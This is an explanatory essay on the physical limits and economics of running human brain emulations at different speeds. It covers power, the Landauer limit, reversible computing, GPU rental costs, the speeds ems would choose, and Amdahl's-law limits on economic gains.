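If each operation takes a fixed amount of energy, an emulation at speedup $s$ needs $s$ times as much power as at 1×. Idle memory also draws some power, so total power may rise more slowly than this at low speedups, but this effect soon becomes negligible as $s$ grows.

Twenty thousand H100s at 700 watts each draw 14 megawatts. That is probably more power than 1× requires, because the same chips might reach 3.6× at full power, but it is close enough for comparison. The table also shows a machine as efficient as the brain, which uses about 20 watts, and a theoretical minimum that the next part explains.

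| Speedup | At the H100's efficiency | At the brain's efficiency | Landauer minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 14 megawatts | 20 watts | 0.15 watts |
| 1,000× | 14 gigawatts | 20 kilowatts | 150 watts |
| 1,000,000× | 14 terawatts | 20 megawatts | 150 kilowatts |

At the H100's efficiency, a 1,000-fold speedup would take the output of about 14 large power stations, and a million-fold speedup would use roughly as much power as all of humanity. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg, 2016) quotes the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who put humanity's power consumption within a factor of two of 10 terawatts.

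A simpler model of the brain would need much less computation. Erdil uses an estimate of 10¹⁵ operations per second for the whole brain, about what one H100 can do on 700 watts. Sandberg suggests that special-purpose hardware could save one or two orders of magnitude, and that simplifying the neuron might save two more. His example is a neuron model that needs 13 operations per millisecond, while the full Hodgkin–Huxley equations need about 1,200.

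Raising the clock rate makes each operation use more energy. A conventional circuit uses ½CV² of energy each time it switches, where C is its capacitance and V is the voltage. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) describes circuits designed to recover this energy, which ordinary chips turn into heat. If the voltage has to rise in proportion to the clock rate, the energy per operation grows with the square of the clock rate and the power with its cube, so doubling the speed would take eight times the power. No commercial chip could run at a thousand times its normal clock rate anyway, so large speedups have to come from doing more work in parallel and spending fewer cycles on each step.

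One defender of the book's 10,000× speedup argued from heat instead of clock rates. Silicon chips give off about 10,000 times as much power per unit of volume as a brain, and on this view the brain is a processor running far below the speed its materials would allow. But silicon uses far more energy per operation than a brain, so its speed advantage on the same work would be less than 10,000×.

Cannell estimated in *Brain Efficiency* that a brain running at gigahertz rates would give off around 10 megawatts and be hotter than the surface of the Sun. The power agrees with the table, but the temperature is right only if the brain loses heat by radiation alone. Critics replied that coolant carries heat away from real chips, and that engineers can make a machine much larger than a skull. Ten megawatts is an ordinary load for a data centre, but it becomes a problem when the machine must also be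 small enough for signals to cross it in a few nanoseconds.

### The least energy a bit can cost

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has an unavoidable cost. Erasing one bit gives off at least

$$
E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2 \approx 2.9\times10^{-21}\ \text{joules at 300 kelvin}
$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ the temperature of the surroundings. Refrigerating the computer doesn't help, because pumping the heat out costs at least as much energy as the lower temperature saves. A computer in a place that is already cold, such as deep space, would really gain.

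Computers routinely erase bits. For example, a chip that adds two numbers and keeps only the sum can't recover the originals. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates that a floating-point operation on N-bit numbers loses between N and N log N bits, or 32 to 160 for 32-bit numbers. An event-driven emulation with five-compartment neurons performs about 3.2×10¹⁷ operations per second at 1×. If each operation loses 160 bits, the minimum power is 0.15 watts, as in the table. The same work gives the switching energy of a modern computer as about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, some 3,500 times Landauer's limit, and a floating-point operation involves thousands of switches. This accounts for much of the 100-million-fold difference between the table's first and last columns.

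The minimum power depends heavily on the model of the brain, and the two models here give values ten orders of magnitude apart. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) assumes 6.24×10¹⁸ operations per second with 128 bits erased in each, which gives 2.4 watts. At the opposite extreme, Sandberg considers a simple neuron model in which the network's chaotic activity loses about one bit per spike. With 10¹¹ neurons firing once a second, erasing only those bits would take about 3×10⁻¹⁰ watts. (Sandberg gives 1.3×10⁻¹⁰ because he uses less than half the correct value for Landauer's limit at body temperature. Correcting this also lowers his upper limit for a 20-watt brain from 1.6×10²² erasures per second to about 6.7×10²¹.)

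Conventional electronics may never get close to Landauer's limit. Cannell argues that a reliable bit needs about 1 electronvolt, some 50 times the limit at room temperature, because a weaker signal would flip at random too often. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* replies that physics allows a machine to recover most of that energy when it erases the bit, and that moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. Cannell agrees that both are possible in principle, but says he is writing about the irreversible chips people know how to build, which turn all of the energy into heat. His figure is the better guide for those chips, and it would raise the minimum in the table to about 8 watts at 1× and 8 megawatts at a million times, before counting the wires.

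### Reversible computers run best slowly

Landauer's limit is a minimum energy for erasing information, so it does not apply to a machine that erases nothing. In reversible logic, the inputs can always be worked out from the outputs, so a computation can run backwards to clear its intermediate results without erasing them. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* notes that reversible gates have no fundamental minimum energy.

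Reversible computers still give off heat in practice, and the amount depends on their speed. The usual method is adiabatic switching, which moves charge in and out of a circuit gradually and returns it to the power supply. Hannah Earley showed in *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (2022) that in this regime the heat from each operation is proportional to the rate of computation. Since a faster machine also performs more operations per second, its power use rises with the square of its speed. Going from 1× to 1,000× on the same hardware would multiply power use by a million.

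This favours many slow chips over a few fast ones. Earley told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock cuts a chip's power to a quarter, so twice as many chips can do the same total work on half the power. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), slow chips might also need less cooling, which would let engineers pack them more closely and shorten the time data spends in transit. AI systems that divide a calculation among many processors could benefit greatly. A fast emulation benefits much less, because adding chips helps only until every part of the brain model has its own circuit. After that, the circuits themselves have to switch faster.

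The same trade-off appears when a reversible machine grows. Suppose that it has $N$ parts, each working at rate $r$. Heat production is proportional to $Nr^2$, and the machine can lose heat only through its surface area $A$. Since the number of parts is proportional to the volume $V$,

$$
r \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{A}{V}}, \qquad \text{total rate} = Nr \lesssim \sqrt{AV}
$$

*On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021) derives the second formula as an upper limit on all such machines. Doubling a machine's width gives it eight times as many parts and about 5.7 times the total computing rate, so each part runs about 30% slower. The larger machine could run more emulations, but each would be slower.

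Designers also can't save unlimited energy by slowing a circuit down, because charge leaks from it all the time. Below a certain speed, leakage wastes more energy than slower switching saves. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) calculates that raising the maximum efficiency by a factor of N requires switching N times more slowly, in a technology whose ratio of leakage time to switching time is N² times as large.

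Reversible circuits also need extra wires and extra steps to undo intermediate results, as *RENESIS* (2026) explains. A brain model would need many of both, because a neuron's voltage leaks away and resets after each spike. The machine would have to either keep a record of the earlier voltages or spend energy erasing them.

The hardware is at an early stage, still a long way from a machine that could run a brain model. About a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips from conventional transistors. Ice River, a test chip from Earley's company Vaire, used about 30% less energy than an ordinary chip on the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. The speed penalty may be avoidable. *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (2022) proposes superconducting circuits that use a bit's momentum to swap its state quickly, and finds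 settings at which a swap dissipates less energy than Landauer's limit.

### Which limit comes first?

Heat and distance work against each other, because a machine has to be large to stay cool and small to be fast. Suppose that it is flat and that coolant can remove a megawatt from each square metre, slightly more than an H100 gives off. A machine of width $L$ can then get rid of $L^2$ megawatts. If it draws $P_1$ megawatts at 1×, heat and distance together limit its speed to

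$$
s < \left(\frac{(1.5\times10^{6})^2}{P_1}\right)^{1/3}
$$

| Efficiency | Power at 1× | Greatest speedup | Width | Power at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 14 megawatts | 5,400× | 280 m | 76 gigawatts |
| 100 times better than the H100 | 140 kilowatts | 25,000× | 59 m | 3.5 gigawatts |
| Brain | 20 watts | 480,000× | 3.1 m | 9.7 megawatts |
| Landauer minimum | 0.15 watts | 2.5 million× | 0.6 m | 370 kilowatts |

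Speed grows only with the cube root of energy efficiency, so a machine that uses a thousandth of the energy can run only ten times faster. These figures are rough, and the last two rows assume memory dense enough to fit. A stacked machine with coolant flowing through it could run faster than these figures.

Today's clusters run far below these speeds because exchanging spikes and reading memory limit them to tens of times real time at best, and usually much less for large networks.

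For custom digital hardware, the time per step is likely to be the first obstacle. At 1,000×, a step lasts about 175 cycles of an H100's clock, and a single hop at the minimum latency given by Kauth and colleagues would take the whole step. Better links and a purpose-built processor might overcome this, but electricity would soon become an obstacle too. If special-purpose chips are 10 to 100 times more efficient, as Sandberg expects, a single emulation at 1,000× would need 140 megawatts to 1.4 gigawatts. Speeds of 10,000× and above would require either steps of no more than about ten cycles and much greater efficiency, or analogue circuits on a scale nobody has built.

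The speed of light is the firmest physical limit, since no improvement in electronics can get around it. It allows a million-fold speedup only in a machine no more than about 1.5 metres across, and whether anyone can build one that small depends on whether the heat can be removed. Landauer's limit is the least restrictive, because even at a 1,000-fold speedup the minimum power it sets would be only about that of a couple of light bulbs.

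## What would slower and faster emulations cost, and which speeds would be chosen?

An emulation that thinks twice as fast needs twice as much computing per hour but no more memory, because it has the same synapses at any speed. If its operator pays for processors and memory separately, one wall-clock hour costs

$$
C(s) = m + c\,s
$$

where $s$ is the speedup, $m$ is the hourly cost of storing the brain's state and $c$ is the hourly cost of computing at 1×. A subjective hour, meaning an hour of model time, costs

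$$
\frac{C(s)}{s} = c + \frac{m}{s}
$$

Suppose, to keep the numbers round, that memory costs \$10 an hour and real-time computing costs \$100.

| Speedup | Cost per wall-clock hour | Cost per subjective hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001× | \$10.10 | \$10,100 |
| 1× | \$110 | \$110 |
| 100× | \$10,010 | \$100.10 |

The slow em has the smallest hourly bill, but each subjective hour costs about a hundred times as much because the em rents its memory for 1,000 hours for every subjective hour. Going from 1× to 100× makes a subjective hour 9% cheaper.

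Memory and computing cost the same at a speed of $m/c$, which is 0.1× in this example. Hanson calls this the "base" speed in *The Ghosts Of Em*. Well below it, slowing down further saves almost nothing. The formula holds up to the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional to speed, which *Scales* calls the top cheap speed. Beyond that, each extra 1% of speed adds more than 1% to the cost.

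### Prices on rented GPUs

Binder's 2026 essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one emulation would cost \$20,000 to \$80,000 an hour. This is the price of renting the 10,000 to 40,000 H100s needed to hold the brain's state, at \$2 an hour each.

An H100 comes with its memory attached, so the operator can't rent the two separately. The bill depends on whichever runs out first:

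$$
C(s) = \$2 \times \max\left(N_{\text{memory}},\; N_{\text{traffic}}\, s\right)
$$

Here $N_{\text{memory}}$ is the number of GPUs needed to store the state, and $N_{\text{traffic}}$ is the number needed to read and write the synapses at 1×. Without pruning, the first is 44,000. The second is 12,000 if scattered reads reach 30% of the chips' peak bandwidth, which gives these costs:

| Speedup | GPUs | Cost per wall-clock hour | Cost per subjective hour |
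|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001× | 44,000 | \$88,000 | \$88 million |
| 1× | 44,000 | \$88,000 | \$88,000 |
| 3.6× | 44,000 | \$88,000 | \$24,000 |
| 100× | 1.2 million | \$2.4 million | \$24,000 |

Between 1× and 3.6×, extra speed is nearly free, because the operator is already paying for processors that would otherwise sit idle. Even the electricity hardly matters. An H100 at full power uses 0.7 kilowatt-hours in an hour, which costs 7 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, against a rent of \$2. If scattered reads reach only 10% of peak bandwidth, the free range ends at 1.2×, and a subjective hour never costs less than about \$73,000. (The last row also assumes a network that can keep up at 100×, which ordinary clusters can't.)

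In Binder's central case, an em costs \$40,000 an hour to run at up to 5× speed, or \$8,000 to \$40,000 per subjective hour. That is 40 to 200 times the \$200 an hour he uses for a senior knowledge worker. He estimates that a language model writes a 2,000-word memo for a few cents, while an em would need several hours at \$40,000 each. At these prices, people would run an em only if they needed that particular person.

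### How slow is worth going?

Hanson asked the research group AI Impacts for figures to work out how slowly the slowest ems would run. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) explains that the group took today's ratio between storage and computing costs as the base speed. Storage and computing had been getting cheaper at similar rates, so that ratio might still roughly hold when ems arrive.

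AI Impacts (2015) assumed that a brain holds 10 to 100 terabytes, with the upper figure based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, at about one byte per connection. Disks cost around \$30 per terabyte. If the operator replaces them every five years, storing a brain costs between 0.7 and 7 cents an hour, according to AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage*.

The cost of computing was much less certain. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* gives a range from \$2 an hour to \$700 billion an hour if the brain's work is measured in arithmetic operations. The range is \$4,700 to \$170,000 an hour if the work is measured by communication, meaning the number of links in a network that a computer can follow each second.

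From figures like these, Hanson estimated that the slowest useful speed is between one hundred-trillionth and one-millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. At the middle speed, an em would experience a little over a year if it had been running since the Big Bang, and about three seconds during an em economy that lasted a thousand years.

The published inputs allow much faster base speeds than Hanson's range includes. Dividing the cheapest storage by the most expensive computing gives the bottom of his range, but dividing the most expensive storage by the cheapest computing gives about 1/30 of human speed, far above the 1/1,000,000 at the top. The communication figures alone give speeds from 1/24,000,000 to 1/67,000 of human speed.

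The assumption of a steady ratio has also become less accurate. *The Ghosts Of Em* says that the ratio had hardly changed in four decades, but AI Impacts noted in 2015 that disk prices had barely fallen since 2011, while computing was getting ten times cheaper roughly every four years. Binder's 2026 figures for large storage systems work out at \$10 to \$50 per terabyte, about the same as in 2015. If computing gets cheaper and storage doesn't, the base speed rises.

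His emulation also needs far more storage. At \$30 per terabyte, disks for 3.5 petabytes would cost \$105,000, or \$2.40 an hour when spread over five years. Computing costs \$24,000 to \$73,000 per subjective hour on the GPUs above, so the base speed is between a 30,000th and a 10,000th of human speed. That is at least 30 times faster than the top of Hanson's range. At a 10,000th, an em would experience one day every 27 years.

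The same difference in storage affects how often an em can back itself up. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects ems to afford an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. At AI Impacts' smaller storage figure, each copy needs \$300 to \$3,000 of disk space, so twelve copies per subjective hour might be affordable. At 3.5 petabytes per copy, twelve copies would need \$1.26 million of disk space, many times the cost of running the em. To back up that often, an em that size would have to save only the synapses that had changed since the last copy.

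### Pausing and taking turns

An em can't run efficiently from disk, because disks are much too slow at fetching synapses from scattered places. To run slowly and cheaply, it would have to run in bursts. The operator loads its state into fast memory, runs it for a while, saves it and gives the machine to another em. Each em is paused most of the time, so its average speed over months is low, although it thinks at an ordinary pace during its turn.

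Taking turns on shared GPUs costs each em far less than running slowly all the time. An em that runs continuously at 0.001× on 44,000 GPUs costs \$88,000 an hour. If 1,000 ems take turns on the same GPUs at 1×, each still averages 0.001×, but its share of the GPUs costs \$88 an hour and its disks cost \$2.40. A paused em needs only the disks, which cost about \$21,000 a year, or twice that with a spare copy.

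However, swapping takes time. If a central storage system can read or write 10 terabytes per second, saving one em takes 350 seconds and loading the next takes another 350. The GPUs are therefore idle for nearly 12 minutes, at a cost of about \$17,000. To keep idle time to a tenth of the total, each em has to run for at least 105 minutes at a time. With 1,000 ems in the queue, each waits 81 days for its next turn.

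Storage attached to each GPU would make the swaps much faster. If every GPU could read and write its own 80 gigabytes at 5 gigabytes per second, a swap would take 32 seconds and cost about \$780. Each em could run for five minutes at a time and wait less than four days for its next turn. But each GPU would need 80 terabytes of this storage to hold its part of all 1,000 ems, and it would cost more than ordinary disks.

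Swapping also lets an em change speed by moving its state to faster or slower hardware. Hanson expects this to be the usual way to make a lasting change, and notes that switching could cost a lot. For a short burst of speed, an em might stay on its current hardware and let it warm up, if the hardware can absorb the extra heat for a while.

### How far does cost stay proportional to speed?

Hanson said on the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that a brain model is so parallel that buying more processors can make an emulation think faster. He expects cost to stay roughly proportional to speed up to perhaps a million times human speed, and to become infinite at some maximum speed, perhaps a billion times human speed.

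The ceiling that communication sets on speed, worked out earlier, gives the shape of that rise. If the ceiling is $s_{\max}$, exchanging spikes takes up a fraction $s/s_{\max}$ of each cycle at speed $s$, so the operator needs more processors to finish the work in the rest:

$$
C(s) = m + \frac{c\,s}{1 - s/s_{\max}}
$$

Compared with running at low speed, computing a subjective hour costs 11% more at a tenth of the maximum speed, twice as much at half the maximum, and ten times as much at nine-tenths. If an 11% premium still counts as "nearly proportional", the top cheap speed is a tenth of the maximum, which is about 10× for a GPU cluster with a 1-microsecond exchange at every step and about 50× for the custom network that Kauth and colleagues designed.

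Hanson's speed of a million times human is much harder to reach. For the premium at that speed to be only 11%, the maximum speed would have to be ten million times human. By the distance limit worked out earlier, that requires a machine no more than 15 centimetres across, and even at the brain's energy efficiency it would give off 20 megawatts. A maximum of a billion times human speed would require a machine no more than 1.5 millimetres across.

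Hanson and Binder price different machines. Hanson assumes hardware built for emulation, after perhaps a century of progress, with very fast circuits and cheap cooling. Binder assumes commercial GPUs at 2026 prices, in a fleet just large enough to store the brain. Once the memory is paid for, cost rises in proportion to speed on Binder's GPUs, as it does on Hanson's hardware, up to a point. Their estimates differ mainly in how much the first subjective hour costs and how fast an emulation can run before cost rises more than proportionally.

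Hanson says in *Researcher returns diminish* that an em at a million times human speed would cost at least a million times as much as one at human speed, which is at least \$24 billion an hour if the human-speed em costs \$24,000 per subjective hour. An em economy needs ems that cost no more than the people they replace, so computing at \$24,000 to \$73,000 per subjective hour would have to become 120 to 360 times cheaper to match Binder's \$200-an-hour worker. This would take 8 to 10 years if prices fell tenfold every four years, the rate AI Impacts reported for arithmetic, but probably longer for an emulation because memory bandwidth has improved much more slowly.

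Hanson also expects ems to use reversible hardware. Running it slowly saves energy, but the operator has to rent more circuits. If a circuit rents for $h$ per second and performs $r$ operations per second, and the energy for each operation costs $e\,r$, then

$$
\text{cost per operation} = \frac{h}{r} + e\,r
$$

The cost per subjective hour is lowest when the two terms are equal, so Hanson expects ems to spend about as much on renting hardware as on powering and cooling it. The cost changes slowly near the minimum. An em that doubles its speed for an afternoon on the same circuits pays 25% more per subjective hour, but one that quadruples it pays more than twice as much.

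Some tasks may justify paying far more than the cheapest rate for extra speed. A forum commenter compared such tasks to high-frequency trading, in which firms have paid for chains of microwave towers to save a millisecond. On this view, most ems would never buy such speed.

### Which speeds would ems choose?

Keith Henson, an engineer and futurist, expected ems to run about as fast as hardware allows. In a passage quoted in *Henson On Ems*, he puts the brain's equivalent clock rate at about 200 cycles per second, so that even moderately fast hardware could run a mind a million times faster. He thought people would want this speed because intelligence is sexually attractive. Hanson answers that speed costs money, so ems will buy only as much speed as their work earns back.

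In *Variations*, another chapter of his book, he estimates that most ems will run at about 1,000 times human speed, with a range of 250× to 4,000×. The first ems would run at close to human speed, but most would soon move to the faster speed.

One reason to run ems fast is that their jobs would change quickly. Hanson expects the em economy to double roughly every month, and an em whose skills go out of date has to retrain. At 1,000×, a month lasts 83 subjective years, long enough for a whole career. At 100×, it lasts about eight, so the job would change several times before the em retired. High speed also helps with projects that would otherwise take much of a doubling time, and in races against competitors.

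Ems that work together would benefit from running at the same speed, so Hanson expects speeds to cluster at a few common values, each about eight times the one below. If one cluster were at 1,000×, its neighbours would be at 125× and 8,000×. A meeting that felt one hour long to ems at 1,000× would feel eight hours long to an em at 8,000×. The slower ems could instead move to faster hardware for the meeting, if the swap were cheap enough. The mismatch with ordinary humans would be far worse, since an em at 1,000× would experience a person's one-minute answer as taking almost 17 hours.

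Hanson expects managers to run faster than the people they manage. A fast manager can keep track of more subordinates and think for longer before answering in a negotiation. He also expects some large pieces of software to have a single, very fast author, who wouldn't have to coordinate with anyone else. However, an em doing many jobs would be less suited to each than a specialist, and would lose time switching between them. Ems would usually run faster during leisure than at work, so that they could sleep or take a holiday and return to work almost at once.

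In one of Hanson's examples, a firm has 256 workers and 64 line managers at 1×, and a chief executive at 21×. A forum commenter asked why the firm wouldn't use 16 workers, 4 managers and a chief executive, all at 16×. This smaller staff would do the same work in the same time, and the firm would store 21 minds instead of 321.

Hanson replied that faster ems must be closer together to talk naturally, so they have to pay for expensive central space, and that most tasks bring little reward for finishing early. Another participant noted that the jobs might need different people, such as translators who each know one language. These are good reasons for some firms, but the objection is strong wherever memory is expensive. On the GPUs priced above, the large slow team would need about 14 million chips. The small fast one would need 4 million, or 12 million if scattered reads are at their least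 efficient, not counting network delays. Unless storage becomes very cheap compared with computing, a firm would have reason to run a few fast ems instead of many slow ones.

Competition could also push speeds too high. An em that thinks faster than the other side has an advantage in a negotiation, but if both sides double their speed, neither gains and both pay more. That may be why Hanson lists overly fast ems among the likely market failures of an em economy.

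### Talking over a distance

Distance pushes speeds down. Two people can talk comfortably if the delay between speaking and hearing a reply adds no more than about a human reaction time, or roughly 0.1 seconds. For an em at 1,000×, 0.1 subjective seconds is 0.1 milliseconds of wall-clock time. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, and the signal has to go there and back, so the ems can be at most 15 kilometres apart. In general, the greatest distance is

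$$
d = \frac{(3\times10^{8}\ \text{m/s}) \times 0.1\ \text{s}}{2\,s} = \frac{15{,}000\ \text{km}}{s}
$$

| Speedup | Greatest distance for easy conversation |
|---|---|
| 1× | 15,000 km |
| 125× | 120 km |
| 1,000× | 15 km |
| 8,000× | 1.9 km |
| 1,000,000× | 15 m |

Hanson gives the same 15 kilometres for an em at 1,000×. In practice the limit would be shorter, because signals travel through optical fibre at about two-thirds of the speed of light and every switch adds a delay. Fibre alone reduces the distance to 10 kilometres.

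Ems further apart could still write to each other, but replies would be too slow for conversation. Between London and New York, which are about 5,600 kilometres apart, a reply would take at least 37 subjective seconds at 1,000×.

At 1,000× or a little below, an em could therefore talk with anyone in an ordinary-sized city without moving its brain. For this reason, Hanson expects ems to crowd into a few large cities and fast ems to pay for places near the centre, although the very fastest may live at the edges. *Variations* adds that typical speeds may slowly fall as cities grow. If a city doubled in width, its residents would have to halve their speed to keep talking comfortably across it.

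### Bodies

In Hanson's account, most ems work in virtual offices and need no physical body. An em that does need a body needs one that moves as quickly as the em thinks, and the simplest way to achieve this is to make the body smaller.

Suppose that an engineer shrinks a body to 1/1,000 of its length and leaves the materials and proportions alone. A muscle's force depends on its cross-section, so it falls by a factor of a million, but the mass of the limb falls by a factor of a billion. The limb therefore accelerates 1,000 times faster, and it has only a thousandth of the distance to cover. With $L$ for length and $a$ for acceleration, the time for a movement is

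$$
t \propto \sqrt{\frac{L}{a}} \propto \sqrt{\frac{L}{1/L}} = L
$$

A body a thousandth as long, 1.7 millimetres tall instead of 1.7 metres, completes each movement in a thousandth of the time. An em running at 1,000× would find it as responsive as a human finds a human body.

Gravity doesn't shrink with the body, so a fall from head height would take about 19 milliseconds, or 19 subjective seconds, instead of the 0.6 seconds a human would expect. Wind would also be a serious nuisance, because its force depends on the body's surface area, and a tiny body has far more surface area for its weight. Hanson mentions both effects.

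A commenter on Hanson's blog asked why an engineer wouldn't build a faster body of normal size. No ordinary material would hold together at 1,000×, because a hand that normally moves at 2 metres per second would have to move at 2 kilometres per second, faster than a rifle bullet, and stop and turn within a fraction of a millisecond.

A more awkward problem is that the brain wouldn't fit in a millimetre-tall body, because storing its 3.5 petabytes takes tens of thousands of today's chips. The em would have to control the body by radio or cable from a machine within the same 15 kilometres.

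An em that works with larger machinery would match its speed to the machine. If a crane takes ten seconds to swing its load, an em at 1,000× would wait nearly three subjective hours for each swing.

### Slow retirement

Hanson expects ems to become set in their ways after at most a few subjective centuries of experience, lose their jobs to younger minds and retire. A retiree with a fixed income can go on living by slowing down. If the income is $y$ per hour, the cost formula gives the speed it can afford:

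$$
s = \frac{y - m}{c}
$$

If memory costs \$10 an hour and real-time computing costs \$100, an emulation needs an hourly income of \$110 to run at human speed and \$11 to run at 0.01× human speed. With \$10 it can store its state but not run, and with \$9 it can't afford the storage.

How far an em can slow down before it reaches that point depends on the price of storage. With Hanson's middle estimate for the base speed, a worker at 1,000× could slow down by a factor of ten trillion and its cost would still fall nearly in proportion. At 2026 disk and GPU prices, the savings would start to level off after a slowdown by a factor of 10 million to 30 million.

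*The Ghosts Of Em* compares slow retirees to ghosts. They watch the working world but respond too slowly to have much influence on it, and working ems can usually ignore them. Slow retirees also depend on the world staying stable for a very long time. At a thousandth of human speed, ten more years of experience take 10,000 calendar years, and a war or an economic collapse during that time could cut off their power.

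## Would faster emulations make an economy grow faster?

An employer with a fixed budget can hire one em at 1,000× or a thousand ems at human speed. If cost is proportional to speed, both choices buy 1,000 subjective hours of work every hour. Suppose the employer spends $B$ dollars an hour on $N$ ems at speedup $s$, and each subjective hour costs $k$ dollars. Then

$$
N s k = B, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{subjective hours of work per hour} = N s = \frac{B}{k}
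$$

The amount of labour depends on the budget and the cost of a subjective hour, and speed only changes how many minds share the work.

Cost isn't exactly proportional to speed, because every em also needs memory. With the round prices used earlier, \$10 an hour for memory and \$100 for real-time computing, a budget of \$110,000 an hour buys the following:

| Speedup | Ems | Subjective hours of work per hour |
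|---|---|---|
| 0.1× | 5,500 | 550 |
| 1× | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10× | 109 | 1,089 |
| 1,000× | 1.1 | 1,100 |

Running ems a thousand times faster than a human yields 10% more work for the same money. On the rented GPUs priced earlier, the gain is much larger between 1× and 3.6×, but it ends at 3.6×.

Hanson uses this equivalence in *Researcher returns diminish* to answer people who imagine a million researchers, each running at a million times human speed. Those researchers could do the work of a trillion people, but they would also cost at least as much as a trillion human-speed ems. The em economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could afford them.

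### Work that one mind does better

When every line of a proof depends on the one before, a faster em can finish it sooner, but extra ems can't. A proof that takes 10,000 subjective hours takes an em 417 days at 1× and ten hours at 1,000×.

Suppose there are a thousand such proofs. The slow ems take one each and finish them all on day 417. The fast em finishes the first after ten hours and the last on day 417, so its proofs arrive in half the time on average. If each proof builds on the one before it, the fast em still finishes on day 417, while the slow ems need more than 1,100 years. Inventions build on one another to some extent, which is the best reason to think that speed could affect growth as well as the order in which work gets done.

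Races and deadlines also favour speed. A firm may pay a great deal to reach a patent office a day before its rival. But much of the winner's gain would otherwise have gone to the rival, so the race adds less to the economy than to the winning firm.

One fast mind would also avoid the time that a team of workers loses to meetings, instructions and misunderstandings. If these take up 30% of the team's working hours, a single mind that needed none of them would produce up to 43% more. At today's growth rate, the world economy takes about eight years to grow by that much. But the gain would happen only once, so it would not permanently raise the growth rate.

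### Amdahl's law for projects

Most projects include steps that thinking can't hurry. Amdahl's law, which limited the gain from extra processors, applies here too. If thinking takes up a share $p$ of a project's duration and the thinkers run at speedup $s$, then

$$
\text{overall gain} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}
$$

A ten-month project might involve seven months of thinking and three months of waiting for experiments, deliveries and slower people. An emulation running at 1,000× would finish the thinking in about five hours, but the project would still take just over three months, making it only 3.3 times as fast overall.

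| Share of the project that is thinking | Gain at 5× | Gain at 100× | Gain at 1,000× | Greatest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 70% | 2.3× | 3.3× | 3.3× | 3.3× |
| 90% | 3.6× | 9.2× | 9.9× | 10× |
| 99% | 4.8× | 50× | 91× | 100× |

For the ten-month project, an em at 1,000× finishes only about 1.5 times sooner than an em at 5×.

Laboratory work can limit the speedup even more. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, neurons grown from stem cells need one to three months to mature before researchers can experiment on them. If a researcher spends a week planning, two months waiting for the cells and a week analysing the results, thinking takes up 19% of the time, so faster thinking can make the whole project at most 1.23 times faster. For the same reason, Binder expects the first human emulation to take at least six months,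 and more realistically over a year, even with superintelligent AI to do the thinking. People or machines would still have to culture cells, prepare tissue and test the method on mice, mostly one step after another.

An em at 1,000× would experience a three-month wait as 250 years, so it would presumably pause or do something else. To stay busy with ten-month projects like the one above, it would need about 430 of them at once, and it would complete about 143 a month. A thousand ems at 1×, also fully busy, would complete the same number a month and keep the same number of experiments running. So speed and number still produce the same output when projects involve waiting, although each project takes three months with the fast em and at least ten with the slow ones.

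A team that thinks quickly can also reduce the share of time it spends waiting, by planning experiments more carefully so that it needs fewer of them, and by running them side by side. Hanson argues that fields which depend only moderately on physical processes can compensate by spending more, and would slow down only modestly. That seems right for testing a thousand alloys, but not for finding out whether a drug is safe after ten years.

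He also expects diminishing returns to thinking. Where economists have measured it, research progress has grown roughly with the square root of the number of researchers, so a thousand times as many researchers would make about 32 times as much progress. He extends this to speed and says that doubling researchers' speed doesn't come close to doubling useful innovation. This extension is less certain than the original finding, because a single fast mind would avoid some of a large research field's waste, such as two groups unknowingly doing the same work.

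### A room where a year passes in a day

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, by the writer Gwern, approaches the question through a room from the anime *Dragon Ball Z*. The room's door opens once a day, and two people who enter live through a year before it next opens, a speedup of 365×.

Gwern could think of surprisingly few uses for a room in which a year passes during one day outside. The occupants age a year, and they have to bring a year's food and every tool they might need. They can't order a part or ask a colleague outside whether an idea is stupid, so a group can easily spend the whole year on a mistake. Nobody inside can run a drug trial on patients outside. A software company could send in its programmers and collect a year's work the next day, but it would still have to test the new features in the real world and get them to customers. And instead of running one server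 in the room for a year, the company could run 365 cheap ones outside for a day, unless it couldn't divide the calculation among them.

The most plausible customers for rooms where time runs faster are firms racing competitors, such as hedge funds. Makers of wine and cheese would also want them. Gwern concludes that a world with such rooms would look much like ours, with sudden bursts of progress in a few fields and probably a one-time boost to the economy.

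Emulations are better placed, in Gwern's view, because of four differences:

- An em can communicate with the outside world while it works. If the wait is too long, it can switch to another task or slow down to real time.
- An em uses ordinary power stations and chip factories, so it doesn't have to carry its own supplies. Many more minds can therefore run fast.
- An em has options that a regular human doesn't have.
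- An em doesn't age, so it could earn a dozen doctorates without using up its best years.

These points answer the complaint that speed would be miserable or useless for the em, but they are a weaker answer to Amdahl's law. Freedom from ageing and cheaper supplies make fast thinking more practical, but they don't shorten the experiments. Switching tasks keeps the em productive, as in the example with 430 projects, but the first project still finishes only when its slowest experiment does.

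Communication helps most. In the sealed room, an emulation may wait a subjective year for an answer from outside. Over a network, a web page that loads in one second takes six subjective minutes at 365×, which is annoying but workable. In mathematics, programming or finance, where workers can get nearly everything they need over a network, communication could raise the share of thinking to 99% or more. Gwern suspects that people who doubt the value of fast minds are picturing the sealed room, and for these fields that is a good reply. Communication helps little with a drug trial, because the patients respond no faster.

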